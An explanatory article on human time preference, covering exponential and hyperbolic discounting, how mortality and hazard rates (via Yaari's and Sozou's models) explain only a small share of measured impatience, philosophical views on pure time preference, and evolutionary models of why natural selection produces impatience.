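# Finite lifespan, mortality awareness and human time preference

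## What do time preference, time horizon and mortality mean?

Time preference is how much more a person values a reward when it comes sooner rather than later. Most people would rather have $100 today than $100 next year, and many will give up a good deal of money to avoid the wait. People live for a limited time, grow frailer with age, and know that they will die. Mortality may explain their impatience, since nobody can enjoy a reward that arrives after their death. Economists, biologists and psychologists have tried to work out how much mortality shapes people's patience and their goals.

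The Scottish economist John Rae, whose 1834 book on capital began the study of choices over time, listed the uncertainty of life among the things that keep people from saving. "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals," he wrote, and he thought that people who spent freely in the West Indies became thrifty once they moved to the healthier parts of Europe. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) recounts this history and how economists later set such motives aside. In 1937 Paul Samuelson proposed a model that combined every reason for preferring the present into a single number. He called the assumption that people behave this way "completely arbitrary," but economists adopted the model almost at once.

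### Discounting and its two common forms

Discounting means valuing a reward less the longer it is delayed. The discount rate is how fast the reward loses value per unit of time, so a high rate means impatience. The discount factor is the share of its value that the reward keeps after a delay of one period.

In Samuelson's model the discount rate is the same at every delay. A reward of size A that arrives after a time t then has a present value of

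V = A·exp(−rt)

where r is the discount rate. With r = 0.05 per year, a reward keeps about 95% of its value for each year of waiting, and $1,000 in ten years is worth about $607 now. This is exponential discounting.

Researchers who fitted curves to people's actual choices usually got a better match from a hyperbolic formula:

V = A/(1 + kt)

Here k sets how steep the discounting is. With k = 0.05 per year, $1,000 in ten years is worth about $667 today under the hyperbolic formula. Over one year, the exponential and hyperbolic formulas give almost the same value ($951 and $952), but over fifty years they give $82 and $286. The gap widens because the hyperbolic discount rate, k/(1 + kt), falls as the delay grows, from 5% a year at the start to 3.3% at ten years and 1.4% at fifty.

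In surveys, too, people's discount rates fall as the delay grows. In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want in a month, a year or ten years in place of $15 now. The median answers were $20, $50 and $100. Frederick and colleagues calculated that these answers imply yearly discount rates of 345% over the month, 120% over the year and 19% over the decade. They also compared average rates across many studies and found that nearly all of the decline came from studies with short delays. Among studies with delays of more than a year, the rate did not fall further.

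Hyperbolic discounting leads to preference reversals. Suppose a very impatient person has k = 1 per month. This person values $120 in a month at 120/2 = $60 today, so they prefer $100 now. If both rewards are delayed by a year, they plan to wait for the larger one, because $100 in 12 months is worth 100/13 = $7.69 today and $120 in 13 months is worth 120/14 = $8.57. When the smaller reward is four months away, both are worth $20. After that, the person prefers the smaller one and abandons the plan, although the offer has not changed. An exponential discounter's preference never reverses this way, because the comparison between the same two rewards depends only on the time between them, which is one month whether the first comes today or next year.

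Experimenters have found such reversals in people and in pigeons. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen let participants choose a snack a week ahead and then, without warning, let them choose again when it was time to eat. Participants picked an unhealthy snack 51% of the time in advance and 83% on the spot.

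The evidence from money choices is less clear, because people are bad at the arithmetic. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, asked participants to value immediate payments such as $50 "shrunk" twelve times by 4%, which is about $31. Although there was no delay, participants undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times. This is the hyperbolic pattern, and it was about as strong as in real choices about delay. A hyperbolic curve drawn from money choices may therefore partly reflect miscalculation. The snack result is harder to explain this way, since choosing between fruit and a candy bar takes no compounding. Enke and colleagues also find that one kind of money test avoids the problem, which is to postpone both payments by the same interval and see whether the choice changes.

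### How researchers measure discounting

Researchers usually measure time preference with the intertemporal choice task, which offers a smaller reward sooner or a larger one later. A single answer sets only a limit on the discount rate. Someone who takes $100 today over $120 in a year has a rate of at least 20% a year, but it could be 500%. Experimenters therefore ask a series of questions, such as $10 today or $11 tomorrow, then $10 or $12, then $10 or $13, and note where the person switches to waiting. The point of indifference lies between the last amount the person refused to wait for and the first they accepted, and researchers use the formulas to calculate a discount rate from it. For someone indifferent between $100 now and $120 in a year, the hyperbolic k is 0.20 and the exponential r is ln(1.2), or about 0.18. Many experimenters pay out one of the choices, picked at random, to give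 participants a reason to answer honestly.

A discount rate measured from choices between money now and money later is hard to interpret. A participant may choose the earlier money because she expects inflation, expects to be richer next year and need the money less, or doubts that the experimenter will ever pay. In theory, someone with access to a bank should compare the offer with the interest rate, in which case her answer reveals nothing about her patience. Frederick and colleagues collected estimates from about forty studies and found yearly discount rates from −6% to infinity, with no sign that later studies were converging. Measured rates also predict behaviour only weakly. Cohen and colleagues report that these rates nearly always explain less than 5% of the differences between people in economic behaviour that involves a trade-off over time.

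The difficulty remains even when the stakes are large and real. When the US military shrank in the 1990s, it offered more than 60,000 people a choice between a lump sum and yearly payments. Servicemen of one grade with nine years' service could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for eighteen years. The lump sum was the better deal only for someone with a discount rate above roughly 17.5%, when interest rates were 7%, yet over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took it. Some may have given up money to leave the military for good, rather than out of striking impatience, because the yearly payments also tied recipients to a reserve role, as Cohen and colleagues point out.

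The most important distinction for the question of mortality is the one Cohen and colleagues draw between the chance of dying before a reward arrives and *pure* time preference, which would remain in a person who was certain to be alive to enjoy it. Frederick and colleagues use "time preference" for something close to this narrower idea, and "time discounting" for all the reasons for valuing a later reward less, which a choice task measures together. The philosopher Derek Parfit defended pure time preference on grounds unrelated to death. He argued that a person's hopes, loves and ideals change over the years, so her distant future self is in some ways a different person, and she may reasonably care about that self less. In the one test that Frederick and colleagues knew of, people who expected to change more did not discount money more steeply. This result does not refute Parfit, because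 his claim was about what is reasonable.

### Time horizon and risk-taking

A time horizon is how far ahead outcomes affect an agent's choices. A lower discount rate tends to lengthen it. At r = 0.05 per year, a reward takes 92 years to lose 99% of its value, and at r = 0.20 it takes 23. But a patient person can have a short horizon. Suppose a woman with a year to live gives next month the same weight as today and cares about nothing after her death. She is perfectly patient, but her horizon is one year. If she instead cared about her grandchildren's future, her horizon might extend decades past her death, with no change in how she discounts her own pleasures. Rae counted this concern for heirs among the main reasons people save.

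Risk-taking, the willingness to accept a chance of loss for a chance of gain, is also distinct from time preference. It doesn't require a delay, so a coin toss that pays out immediately can test it on its own. A person can take risks, such as climbing mountains, and still save for retirement.

In practice, impatience is hard to distinguish from a dislike of uncertainty, because a later reward is usually less certain. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma offered one group of people 100 Dutch florins immediately or 110 in a month, and 82% took the immediate money. They offered another group the same sums at the same dates, but with only a 50% chance of getting either, and 39% chose the earlier sum. Since the delay was the same, much of the first group's apparent impatience was probably a preference for certainty.

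Some economists have inferred discount rates from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, reasoning that a person who cares little about distant years loses less by endangering them. These estimates vary with the method used. Frederick and colleagues report that the first, by W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, was about 11% a year. Using other methods on the same data, Viscusi and Moore got about 2% in one paper and a range of 1% to 14% in another.

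### The hazard rate and human ageing

The hazard rate is the chance of dying per unit of time, given survival so far. Fewer Americans die at 95 than at 85, but only because so few live that long. The hazard rate is nearly three times as high at 95.

Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026), in *United States Life Tables, 2024*, give the official American figures:

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Roughly one in | Average years left |
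|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 10,200 | 69.5 |
| 30 | 0.13% | 790 | 50.3 |
| 50 | 0.39% | 260 | 32.0 |
| 70 | 1.81% | 55 | 16.0 |
| 90 | 13.80% | 7 | 4.6 |

The risk of dying grows roughly exponentially with age. The British actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed this in 1825, and Gompertz's law gives the hazard rate at age x as a·exp(bx), where a and b are constant for a given population. Between 30 and 90, the American risk grows about 109-fold, doubling about every nine years. The fit is only rough, since the risk takes about twelve years to double between 30 and 50 but about seven between 70 and 90. This is partly because accidents and violence, which have little to do with bodily decline, make up much of the small risk at 30.

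Ageing here means the bodily decline that makes the hazard rate rise with age. By this definition young children are not ageing, because their risk of death falls until about age ten. A newborn has a 0.55% chance of dying in the first year, a yearly risk that Americans do not face again until about 55. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023, men's risk is more than twice women's at 30, but only about a quarter higher at 90.

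These tables describe an imaginary group of people who spend their whole lives under the death rates of a single year. A person who is 30 now will turn 90 in the 2080s, and nobody knows what death rates will be then. So even a well-informed person has only a rough idea of her own hazard rate.

### Four facts that always occur together

Four facts occur together in humans: death can come at any time, its risk rises with age, people know this, and natural selection shaped their preferences through a long line of ancestors who aged and died. Some impatience may therefore be inborn, regardless of how long a person expects to live.

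Ordinary adults have all four, so it is hard to tell which one causes a given behaviour. Some cases partly separate them. A patient wrongly diagnosed with a terminal illness has new beliefs about death but the same hazard rate as before. A soldier at the front faces a high hazard rate, almost none of it due to ageing. Pigeons, as far as anyone knows, have no idea that they will die, yet they reverse their preferences as rewards draw near, just as people do. So this feature of impatience, at least, does not seem to require awareness of death. It may not require an inborn taste for the present either, since uncertainty about how dangerous a wait will be can also produce hyperbolic discounting.

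Two imaginary agents help to distinguish the facts. A *non-ageing agent* has a hazard rate that does not rise with time lived, though it can still die. A *deathless agent* has a hazard rate of zero. An agent whose risk stayed for ever at that of an American aged 30 would live about 790 years on average, but would still die. A non-ageing agent can also be short-lived. With the constant risk of a 90-year-old, it would live about seven years on average.

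Removing ageing would affect time preference differently from removing death. People who did not age would still face danger, so they would still have a reason to want rewards early, since they might die before receiving them. But that reason would not grow stronger with the years. If people could not die, the reason would disappear, but a woman who became immortal overnight would keep whatever impatience she had inherited. If nobody told her, she would also go on saving for old age and writing her will. By contrast, an agent with no evolutionary past could be mortal, and know it, and still have no inborn preference for the present.

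## How much impatience can the risk of death explain?

Life tables show how much reason the risk of death gives a person to prefer earlier rewards. The economist Menahem Yaari built the standard model of this reason in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965).

### Yaari's model of an uncertain lifetime

Yaari's consumer does not know how long she will live. She plans how much to spend at each future time t, written c(t), and gets satisfaction u(c(t)) from it if she is still alive. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, writes out what she tries to maximise, which is her expected satisfaction up to the moment of death, discounted at her rate of pure time preference ρ. She enjoys the spending she has planned for time t only if she lives that long, so this comes to

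∫ S(t)·exp(−ρt)·u(c(t)) dt

where S(t) is her chance of being alive at time t. If her hazard rate is a constant μ, then S(t) = exp(−μt), and the two factors combine into exp(−(ρ + μ)t). She makes the same plans as a deathless person with a discount rate of ρ + μ. (Olivier Blanchard later built a model of a whole economy on this constant-hazard case.) If her hazard rate changes with age, her discount rate at each date is ρ plus the hazard rate at that date.

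This result assumes that she cares about nothing after her death. Suppose her heirs would receive the money, and that a dollar in their hands matters to her a fraction θ as much as a dollar in her own. Her discount rate for a short delay is then ρ + (1 − θ)μ. When θ = 1, she values the payment equally whether she or her heirs receive it, so μ drops out. A parent of young children may have a θ above 1, because the family would need the money more without her. Her mortality then makes her slightly more patient about money. She might buy life insurance for the same reason. This adjustment doesn't apply to rewards that heirs can't inherit, such as a good meal.

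Annuities, which pay an income for as long as the buyer lives, also change the result. Suppose 100 men aged 79 each put $100 into a pool that earns 3% interest and will be shared only among the survivors. After a year the pool holds $10,300. About five of the men have died, so each survivor gets $108.42, a return of 8.4% instead of 3%. The extra return makes up for the 5% chance of dying, since 95% of $108.42 is $103, the amount a man certain to live would have if he left his $100 in the bank. In general, a fair annuity pays about μ more than the interest rate, which cancels the μ in the buyer's discount rate. The same is true of borrowing. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* describes a "negative annuity," in which a person with a chance p of dying receives $1 now and repays 1/(1 − p) dollars only if she survives.

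The buyer still values next year's money less because she may die, but the annuity pays her enough to wait anyway. Few people buy annuities, and real ones cost more than the fair price, so for most people annuities don't fully offset this discounting.

### What the life tables imply

A young adult's hazard rate is about 0.001 per year. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 111 deaths per 100,000 Americans aged 25 to 34 in 2025. At that rate, a person has a 99% chance of surviving ten years. A hazard rate of 0.05, which American men reach at about 79 and women at about 82, gives a 61% chance if it stays constant.

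For comparison, a fairly typical participant in an experiment is indifferent between $700 now and $1,000 in a year, so her discount rate is −ln(0.7), or about 36% a year. *Individual Discount Rates* (Matousek, Havranek and Irsova) combines the results of many experiments and finds an average of 33%, after correcting for the tendency of unintuitive results to go unpublished.

| Hazard rate per year | Americans with about this risk | Chance of surviving ten years at this rate | Value now of $1,000 in a year | Share of the 36% explained |
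|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Aged 25 to 34 | 99% | $999 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | Men of 79, women of 82 | 61% | $951 | 14% |
| 0.357 | Men of 97, women of 99 | 3% | $700 | 100% |

If the participant is a young adult who discounts only because she may die, she should turn down anything less than $999. Mortality would explain her whole discount rate only if she had a 30% chance of dying within the year.

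Some of the 36% may not reflect discounting, because an extra dollar usually brings less satisfaction to someone who already has more. If satisfaction grows with the square root of the money, for example, she discounts satisfaction at only about 18% a year, which is still about 180 times her hazard rate.

Mortality explains even less over short delays. A young adult's chance of dying within a month is roughly 1 in 12,000, yet people in Thaler's survey wanted $20 in a month instead of $15 now. In *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found that, on top of ordinary discounting, people mark down money by about 6% and other rewards by about 25% merely because they are not immediate. The risk of death over a short wait is close to zero whatever the reward is, so it cannot explain the 25% markdown or why the markdown is smaller for money.

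*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) puts the general gap at a factor of 10 to 100, for animals as well as people. The paper suggests other causes for the remainder, such as missed opportunities during the wait, poverty, and risk aversion. Someone living close to subsistence may be unable to wait, however little she discounts the future. Even for people who are better off, risk aversion can matter more than the risk of death. In the paper's model, it lowers the effective growth rate of an uncertain reward by ησ²/2, where η measures risk aversion and σ is the yearly volatility. With η = 2 and a volatility of 20%, the reduction is 4 percentage points a year, forty times the young adult's hazard rate.

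Mortality can still determine a choice when the reward for waiting grows slowly. Tannira and Bettencourt's rule is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than one discounts it. In the experiment above, the money grows by 43% in a year, so a hazard rate of 0.1% makes no difference. But in their model of retirement, where mortality is the only reason for discounting, the reward for continuing to work grows more and more slowly with age, while the hazard rate rises. The two rates cross between ages 62 and 67, close to when Americans retire. To get this result, however, they had to assume a 0.7% yearly risk of death at 65, while the life tables give 1% to 1.6%.

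### An unknown hazard rate

Mortality produces exponential discounting if the hazard rate is known and constant, but people's choices usually fit a hyperbola better. In 1998 the evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou showed that a constant hazard rate can produce hyperbolic discounting if the person does not know the rate.

Suppose that half of all promised rewards are safe and the other half have a hazard rate of 10% a year. The average hazard rate is 5% at first. After twenty years only about 14% of the risky rewards remain, so most of the remaining rewards are safe, and the average hazard rate across all of them has fallen to about 1.2%. A person who can't tell the two kinds apart should therefore discount more heavily over the first years of a wait than over the later ones.

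Sozou replaced the two hazard rates with a continuous range of them. Let λ be the unknown hazard rate, and let the person's beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that rates near zero are the most likely and high ones increasingly unlikely. For any particular λ, the chance of surviving to time t is exp(−λt). Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, retrace his derivation, which averages this chance over all the possible rates:

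S(t) = ∫ (1/k)·exp(−λ/k)·exp(−λt) dλ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. Its parameter k, which measures how steeply a person discounts, is the average hazard rate she expects.

The derivation assumes that the hazard rate is constant, that the person has no pure time preference, and that she is risk-neutral, so a 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 to her. The curve is an exact hyperbola only if her beliefs about the hazard rate follow an exponential distribution. Tannira and Bettencourt give the result for a wider family of beliefs. As the person becomes surer of the hazard rate, the curve approaches an exponential.

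Realistic death rates are too low to explain much impatience. In the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + kt), where k is the expected hazard rate, indifference between $700 now and $1,000 in a year requires k = 0.43, or a hazard of 43% a year. With k = 0.001, the hyperbola gives a 95.2% chance of surviving fifty years and the exponential gives 95.1%, a difference too small to detect in people's choices. Ageing also makes the discount rate rise with delay, whereas a hyperbola requires it to fall. The Social Security Administration's table implies that an American man of 30 should discount for the risk of death at about 0.2% a year at first, 2.3% a year at a delay of forty years and 16% at sixty.

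Sozou's formula fits better if the hazard is anything that might destroy the reward, such as theft, decay or a broken promise. Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested this version on 31 students in Tokyo. The students chose between hypothetical sums of money now and ¥1,000 after delays of a week to 25 years, and then estimated their chance of getting the delayed money. Their estimates fell hyperbolically with delay, to about 60% at one year. Students whose confidence fell faster tended to discount more steeply. Hardly any of this doubt can have been about death, since nearly everyone their age survives the next year.

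However, the students discounted the delayed payment less than their doubts about receiving it would imply. The median k was about 0.18 a year, which makes ¥1,000 in a year worth about ¥850 now. A risk-neutral person who gave the payment a 60% chance would value it at only ¥600. The students seem to have partly ignored their doubts, perhaps because the money was imaginary. Takahashi and colleagues concluded that people also dislike waiting as such. They based this on finding no correlation between discounting and a measure of aversion to the uncertainty, which is weak evidence in so small a group.

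In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) raised the more basic objection that Sozou's model does not predict preference reversals. The impatient person with k = 1 per month plans a year ahead to wait for $120 in month 13 rather than take $100 in month 12. If her k comes from an unknown hazard and the offer still stands in month 12, she has learned that the risk was lower than she feared. The expected hazard rate after a time t is k/(1 + kt), as in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), so hers has fallen from 1 per month to 1/13. The $120 is now worth 120 × 13/14, or about $111, so she keeps to her plan, whereas real people often change their minds at this point.

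Sozou's model would predict a reversal only if someone ignored what they had learned from waiting and judged every offer as if it were new. Natural selection might have produced such a fixed habit. Dasgupta and Maskin themselves explain reversals by uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. A blackbird may wait for a distant crop of blackberries because they might ripen early. As time passes and they don't, the chance of early ripening shrinks, and the smaller but nearer crop of raspberries becomes the better choice.

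### Is the remaining impatience rational?

Most of a young adult's measured impatience has causes other than the risk of death. Some of these causes, such as poverty or doubt that a promise will be kept, are good reasons to take a reward early. Philosophers disagree about whether pure time preference, Yaari's ρ, can also be rational. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit (1984) notes that all plausible theories of self-interest allow a person to discount for uncertainty, but not for mere distance in time.

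Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, thought that a rational person gives equal weight to every part of her life. In a 1928 analysis of how much a nation should save, the mathematician Frank Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments ethically indefensible and blamed it on a weak imagination. Ramsey was weighing the interests of different generations, so his view does not settle whether one person may discount her own later enjoyments.

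Parfit thought the best argument for giving present and future pains equal weight was that a pain does not hurt less because it comes later. But he pointed out that anyone who puts their own interests first cannot use this argument, because a pain also does not hurt less when someone else feels it. If people may care more about a pain because it is their own, it is unclear why they may not care more about it because it comes sooner. The argument still works for someone who cares equally about everyone, but for others it would also rule out special concern for oneself.

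Parfit's hospital case is strong evidence against the claim that timing, unlike identity, never matters. A patient has just woken up with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours, and would not think this hope irrational. They would not hope for it only because the past is beyond their control, since they would also dread an hour of future pain that they could not prevent. But the case does not show that a person may care less about next year than about tomorrow, because he will still have to feel a distant pain, whereas a past one is over.

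Parfit's positive argument for discounting is that a person's distant future self is partly someone else. The argument depends on what he called connectedness, the number of direct psychological links, such as memories, beliefs, intentions and character traits, between a person now and the same person later.

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, objects that different links fade at different speeds. The fragile links, such as everyday memories, go first, and the durable ones that remain fade slowly, so the discount rate falls with delay, as it does with Sozou's mixture of hazard rates. A person who discounts in this way can make a series of trades that leaves her worse off. In Ahmed's example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. By Tuesday she has become impatient about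 Wednesday, and she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She accepted both trades willingly, but they leave her with 50 units on each day instead of 60.

Alice could avoid the loss by becoming more patient at exactly the right rate as she ages, but Ahmed sees no reason why age should affect a person's concern for her future in this way. A follower of Parfit could reply more convincingly that if Alice on Tuesday is to some degree a different person from Alice on Monday, the two are working against each other, as two generations might, and neither need be irrational. Ahmed's example shows that such discounting is wasteful, but not that Alice is wrong to care less about a future self who has less in common with her.

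Even if Parfit is right, his argument probably justifies only a modest discount rate. A rate of 36% a year would be justified only if a person's connectedness to her future self fell by 30% in one year and 97% in ten. There is no agreed way to measure connectedness, but most adults keep far more than 3% of their character, beliefs and attachments over a decade.

People seem to discount partly for Parfit's reason, contrary to the result of the one earlier test that Frederick and colleagues knew of. In *Psychological connectedness and intertemporal choice*, the more closely participants felt that two parts of their lives were connected, the less they discounted money and good days at work over the time between. Participants also read about characters who were due to go through a life-changing event, and preferred that the characters receive benefits before it and bear costs after it. These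 choices suggest a source of impatience that would remain in someone who could not die, though they do not show that such impatience is rational.

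## Why would natural selection produce impatience?

Natural selection may have given people an impatience that does not depend on how long they expect to live. In evolutionary models of time preference, children inherit their parents' time preferences, and the preferences that spread are those whose carriers leave the most descendants in the long run. The models therefore measure success by offspring rather than money or pleasure. They assume that people like food, safety and status because these helped their ancestors raise children.

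People need inborn tastes because their own experience is a poor guide to which choices lead to more children. Robson and Robalino (2025) show why in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Suppose the better of two ways of life gives a person two offspring with probability two-thirds and one otherwise, while the worse gives two with probability one-third and one otherwise. Someone who tries each once and then sticks with the one that produced more offspring, tossing a coin if they tie, ends up with the worse one a third of the time. An inherited taste for the better one avoids this mistake because it reflects the results of many generations.

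### Early offspring in a growing population

In a hypothetical population that reproduces asexually, nobody dies before 40. Everyone in one family line has two children at 20, and everyone in another has two at 40. Forty years after the founders' birth, the first line has four newborns and the second has two. Members of the second line would need four children each to keep up, so a birth at 40 is worth only half as much as a birth at 20, even though nobody risks dying in between. Halving over 20 years is a discount rate of ln(2)/20, or about 3.5% a year, which is also the growth rate of a population that doubles every 20 years.

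If half of all adults die between the ages of 20 and 40, only half of the second line live to have children, so each survivor needs eight. The discount rate rises to ln(4)/20, or about 6.9% a year, with half coming from growth and half from mortality.

Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, derive the general result. Let S be the chance of surviving each year, λ the factor by which the population grows each year, and x₁, x₂ and so on the number of offspring a person can expect to have at each age if she is alive. These quantities satisfy

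1 = S·x₁/λ + S²·x₂/λ² + S³·x₃/λ³ + …

Each year of delay multiplies the weight of a birth by S/λ, so a person who gives up one birth now needs λ/S births next year to keep her line growing as fast. Selection favours the line with the largest λ, and hence people who act as if they discounted at the rate

ln λ − ln S = population growth rate + mortality rate

This has the same form as the discount rate ρ + μ of Yaari's consumer, with population growth in place of pure time preference. Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evolution of Impatience* that even a very patient person will act impatiently if she knows she may die. Only the part of the discount rate due to population growth would then have to be inborn.

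When mortality is zero, the rate of impatience in the formula equals the population growth rate. A population without deaths would still grow if anyone had children, so selection would favour some impatience. The rate would fall to zero only if births also stopped, and then selection would have no new generations to act on.

Removing mortality might not lower the discount rate that natural selection favours. In a population with 2% mortality and 1% growth, selection favours discounting at 3% a year. If deaths stopped and people kept having children at the same ages, the population would grow at 3%, and the favoured rate would still be 3%. Robson and Samuelson get this result because they assume the risk of death is the same at every age. Under that assumption, the rate depends only on how many children people have and when they have them.

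Over the long run, however, births and deaths among our ancestors must have nearly balanced, because even slow growth over two million years would have produced an impossibly large population. With growth near zero, the formula gives a discount rate about equal to the mortality rate. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates from present-day hunter-gatherers, whose yearly risk of death rises from about 1% at age ten to 4% at sixty. Discount rates estimated from people's behaviour are often several times higher, so economists have looked for other factors that could have raised the evolved rate.

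Robson and Robalino argue that preferences about the distant future could have evolved even among hunter-gatherers, who could hardly store food, because these people moved resources through time by sharing. Adults fed the young for many years, and the young later fed the next generation, which works much like a loan.

### Relatedness and the 2% interest rate

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers proposed that sexual reproduction makes people impatient. In his argument, a mother can use a resource now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds when she is as old as her mother is now. At the same age, the two have the same prospects of further children, so the resource would help either of them equally. But the daughter carries only half of her mother's genes, so for passing on those genes, the investment is worthwhile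 only if it at least doubles in a generation.

In Taiwan in 1906, a generation lasted 28.9 years, and doubling an investment in that time requires a return of ln(2)/28.9, or 2.4% a year. Rogers concluded that the long-run interest rate, after inflation, should be about 2%, close to what economists observe. If the rate were higher, people would invest more for their descendants, which would lower it.

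Rogers also worked out how discounting should change with age, assuming that each benefit goes to whichever family member it would help most. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, he found that a 20-year-old woman should discount benefits by 5.9% a year over the first five years of delay, 5.0% over the next five, and then 1.2% and 0.7% over the following two five-year periods. The rate starts high because she is using up her fertile years, so a later benefit can protect fewer births. It falls because more of the later benefits go to her children, who are approaching their own fertile years. At 20, she should value help that arrives when she is 40 about 53% as much as the same help now.

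Older people already pass most benefits to their descendants, so Rogers predicted that they would discount less than young adults. The overall level of mortality made almost no difference. He got nearly the same curve with a life expectancy of 20 as with one of 80, because a population with more deaths must also have more births to avoid dying out.

As evidence, Rogers pointed to high crime rates among young adults and to studies that found higher discount rates in students than in people near retirement. The second comparison is weak because the studies of students used choices between sums of money, while the studies of older people looked at savings.

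The prediction of a 2% interest rate does not hold up. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also called *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, point out that mothers have children at different ages. A woman who gives birth at 20 would need her investment to double in 20 years, a return of 3.5% a year, to make it worth saving for that daughter in the way Rogers describes. A woman who gives birth at 30 would need only 2.3%. One interest rate cannot match both, so most of these investments would not be at the balance point his calculation requires. In Robson and Szentes's example, mothers do help their daughters, but the daughters receive the help at a younger age than the mothers give it.

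Their other main objection is that Rogers valued all newborns equally, although a child whose mother has saved for her has better prospects than one who gets nothing. In their example, people with the preferences Rogers derived would save too little. He also ignored the chance that the child dies before the money reaches her.

These objections don't undermine the general method, or the point that a parent's half-relatedness to her children affects how she weighs their future against her own present. But that relatedness may not make people less patient. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, find that sexual reproduction leads parents to spend more on their own survival and less on their newborns, who share only half their genes. Adults then live longer, and their lower risk of death gives them less reason to discount the future.

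### Risks that strike everyone at once

Population growth also depends on whether people face their risks separately or together. Suppose a family's size is multiplied by 1.5 in a good year and 0.5 in a bad one, with equal chance of each. If families face this risk separately, half do well in any year and half do badly, and the population stays the same size. If all families have good and bad years together, one good year and one bad year leave the population at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its starting size, a long-run factor of √0.75, or about 0.87, a year. After twenty years the population will typically have shrunk to about 6% of its original size.

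Droughts, epidemics and hard winters are shared risks of this kind. Robson and Samuelson show that if they hit all ages equally, they slow population growth without changing the discount rate that selection favours. A disaster that kills half of every family line leaves their relative sizes unchanged, so a line that gained on the others in ordinary years by reproducing early keeps its lead. The favoured rate is therefore the average mortality rate plus the rate at which the population would have grown if people had faced the same average risk separately. Actual growth is slower, so adding it to mortality underestimates the favoured rate.

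The error is large in the example. The population there is dying out, but if its two factors were about 15% higher, at 1.73 and 0.58, it would neither grow nor shrink in the long run. Its mean factor would then be about 1.15, and selection would favour a discount rate of about 14% a year on top of mortality. Among populations with no long-run growth, those with more shared risk should therefore evolve more impatience.

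*Impatience and aggregate risk* (Collins, 2013) gives an extreme case in which either everyone has two offspring or everyone has none. If everyone has none, the population dies out, so the only patience that can matter for selection is the kind suited to a population that doubles.

Robson and Robalino estimate how far this could raise the human rate. They take the birth rate of the Ache, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay, and suppose that women have 0.15 daughters a year from age 15 to 45 and that nobody dies before 45. Such a population would grow by about 5.5% a year, which is the discount rate selection would favour. Deaths must cancel this growth for the population to stay level in the long run. Ordinary deaths of 2% a year are not enough, but a yearly 5% chance of losing half the population would roughly make up the difference, as would a yearly 1% chance of losing 97%. The rarer catastrophe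 adds only about 1 percentage point to a person's yearly risk of dying, but about 3.5 points to the discount rate.

As evidence that such catastrophes happen, they cite a genetic study which found that the population of human ancestors fell from about 100,000 to about 1,000 somewhat less than a million years ago. This is poor support for the calculation, because a catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1% would come about once a century, and the study found one collapse, after which the population stayed low for some 100,000 years. Smaller disasters may have been common, but a famine confined to one valley is closer to an individual risk, because a family line with members elsewhere will survive it.

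The effect also depends on the model's assumptions. Robson and Robalino report that in a model where births and deaths happen continuously at rates that do not depend on age, it makes no difference whether people share a risk. It generally does make a difference when the rates depend on age, as they do in humans.

### How impatience should change with age

Robson and Samuelson leave out ageing by giving everyone the same average risk of death at every age. In 2003 Peter Sozou and Robert Seymour let selection shape ageing and time preference together. *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* (Chu, Chien and Lee, 2008) reports Sozou and Seymour's result that adults should become less patient with age, because their mortality rises and their fertility falls ever faster. Animals that evolved under greater unavoidable danger should be less patient at every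 age. Sozou and Seymour also argued that ageing is partly a result of discounting. An animal that spends its energy on early offspring has less left for repairing its body, so it declines sooner.

Chu and colleagues model how an animal divides its energy between growth, survival and reproduction. In their model, an adult's discount rate is the sum of the mortality rate, the population growth rate and the rate at which the energy needed for each birth increases. If mortality is 2% a year, the population is not growing and the energy needed for a birth rises by 5% a year, the discount rate is 7%. Every term except population growth increases later in life, so adults become more impatient.

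Children have a different reason to be impatient. A child who dies before maturity leaves no offspring, whether she dies at five or at ten, so the risk of death has no effect on how she should weigh food at five against food at ten. But early food makes her bigger sooner, and a bigger child can gather more food, which makes her grow faster still. This compounding return is highest just after birth and falls as she approaches her full size. The discount rate is therefore U-shaped over a lifetime, falling from birth until about maturity and rising in later adulthood.

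When parents feed their children, the U becomes flatter. A small child would gain by borrowing food against her future, but selection would not favour paying it back. A parent can give her the food instead. Selection favours such gifts as long as the child's extra growth adds more to the family's long-run numbers than the parent would have added by keeping the food. If parents could make every worthwhile gift without waste, the discount rate would be the same at all ages and equal to the population growth rate. Some parents die early and some fathers doubt that a child is theirs, so Chu and colleagues expect the U to flatten but not to disappear.

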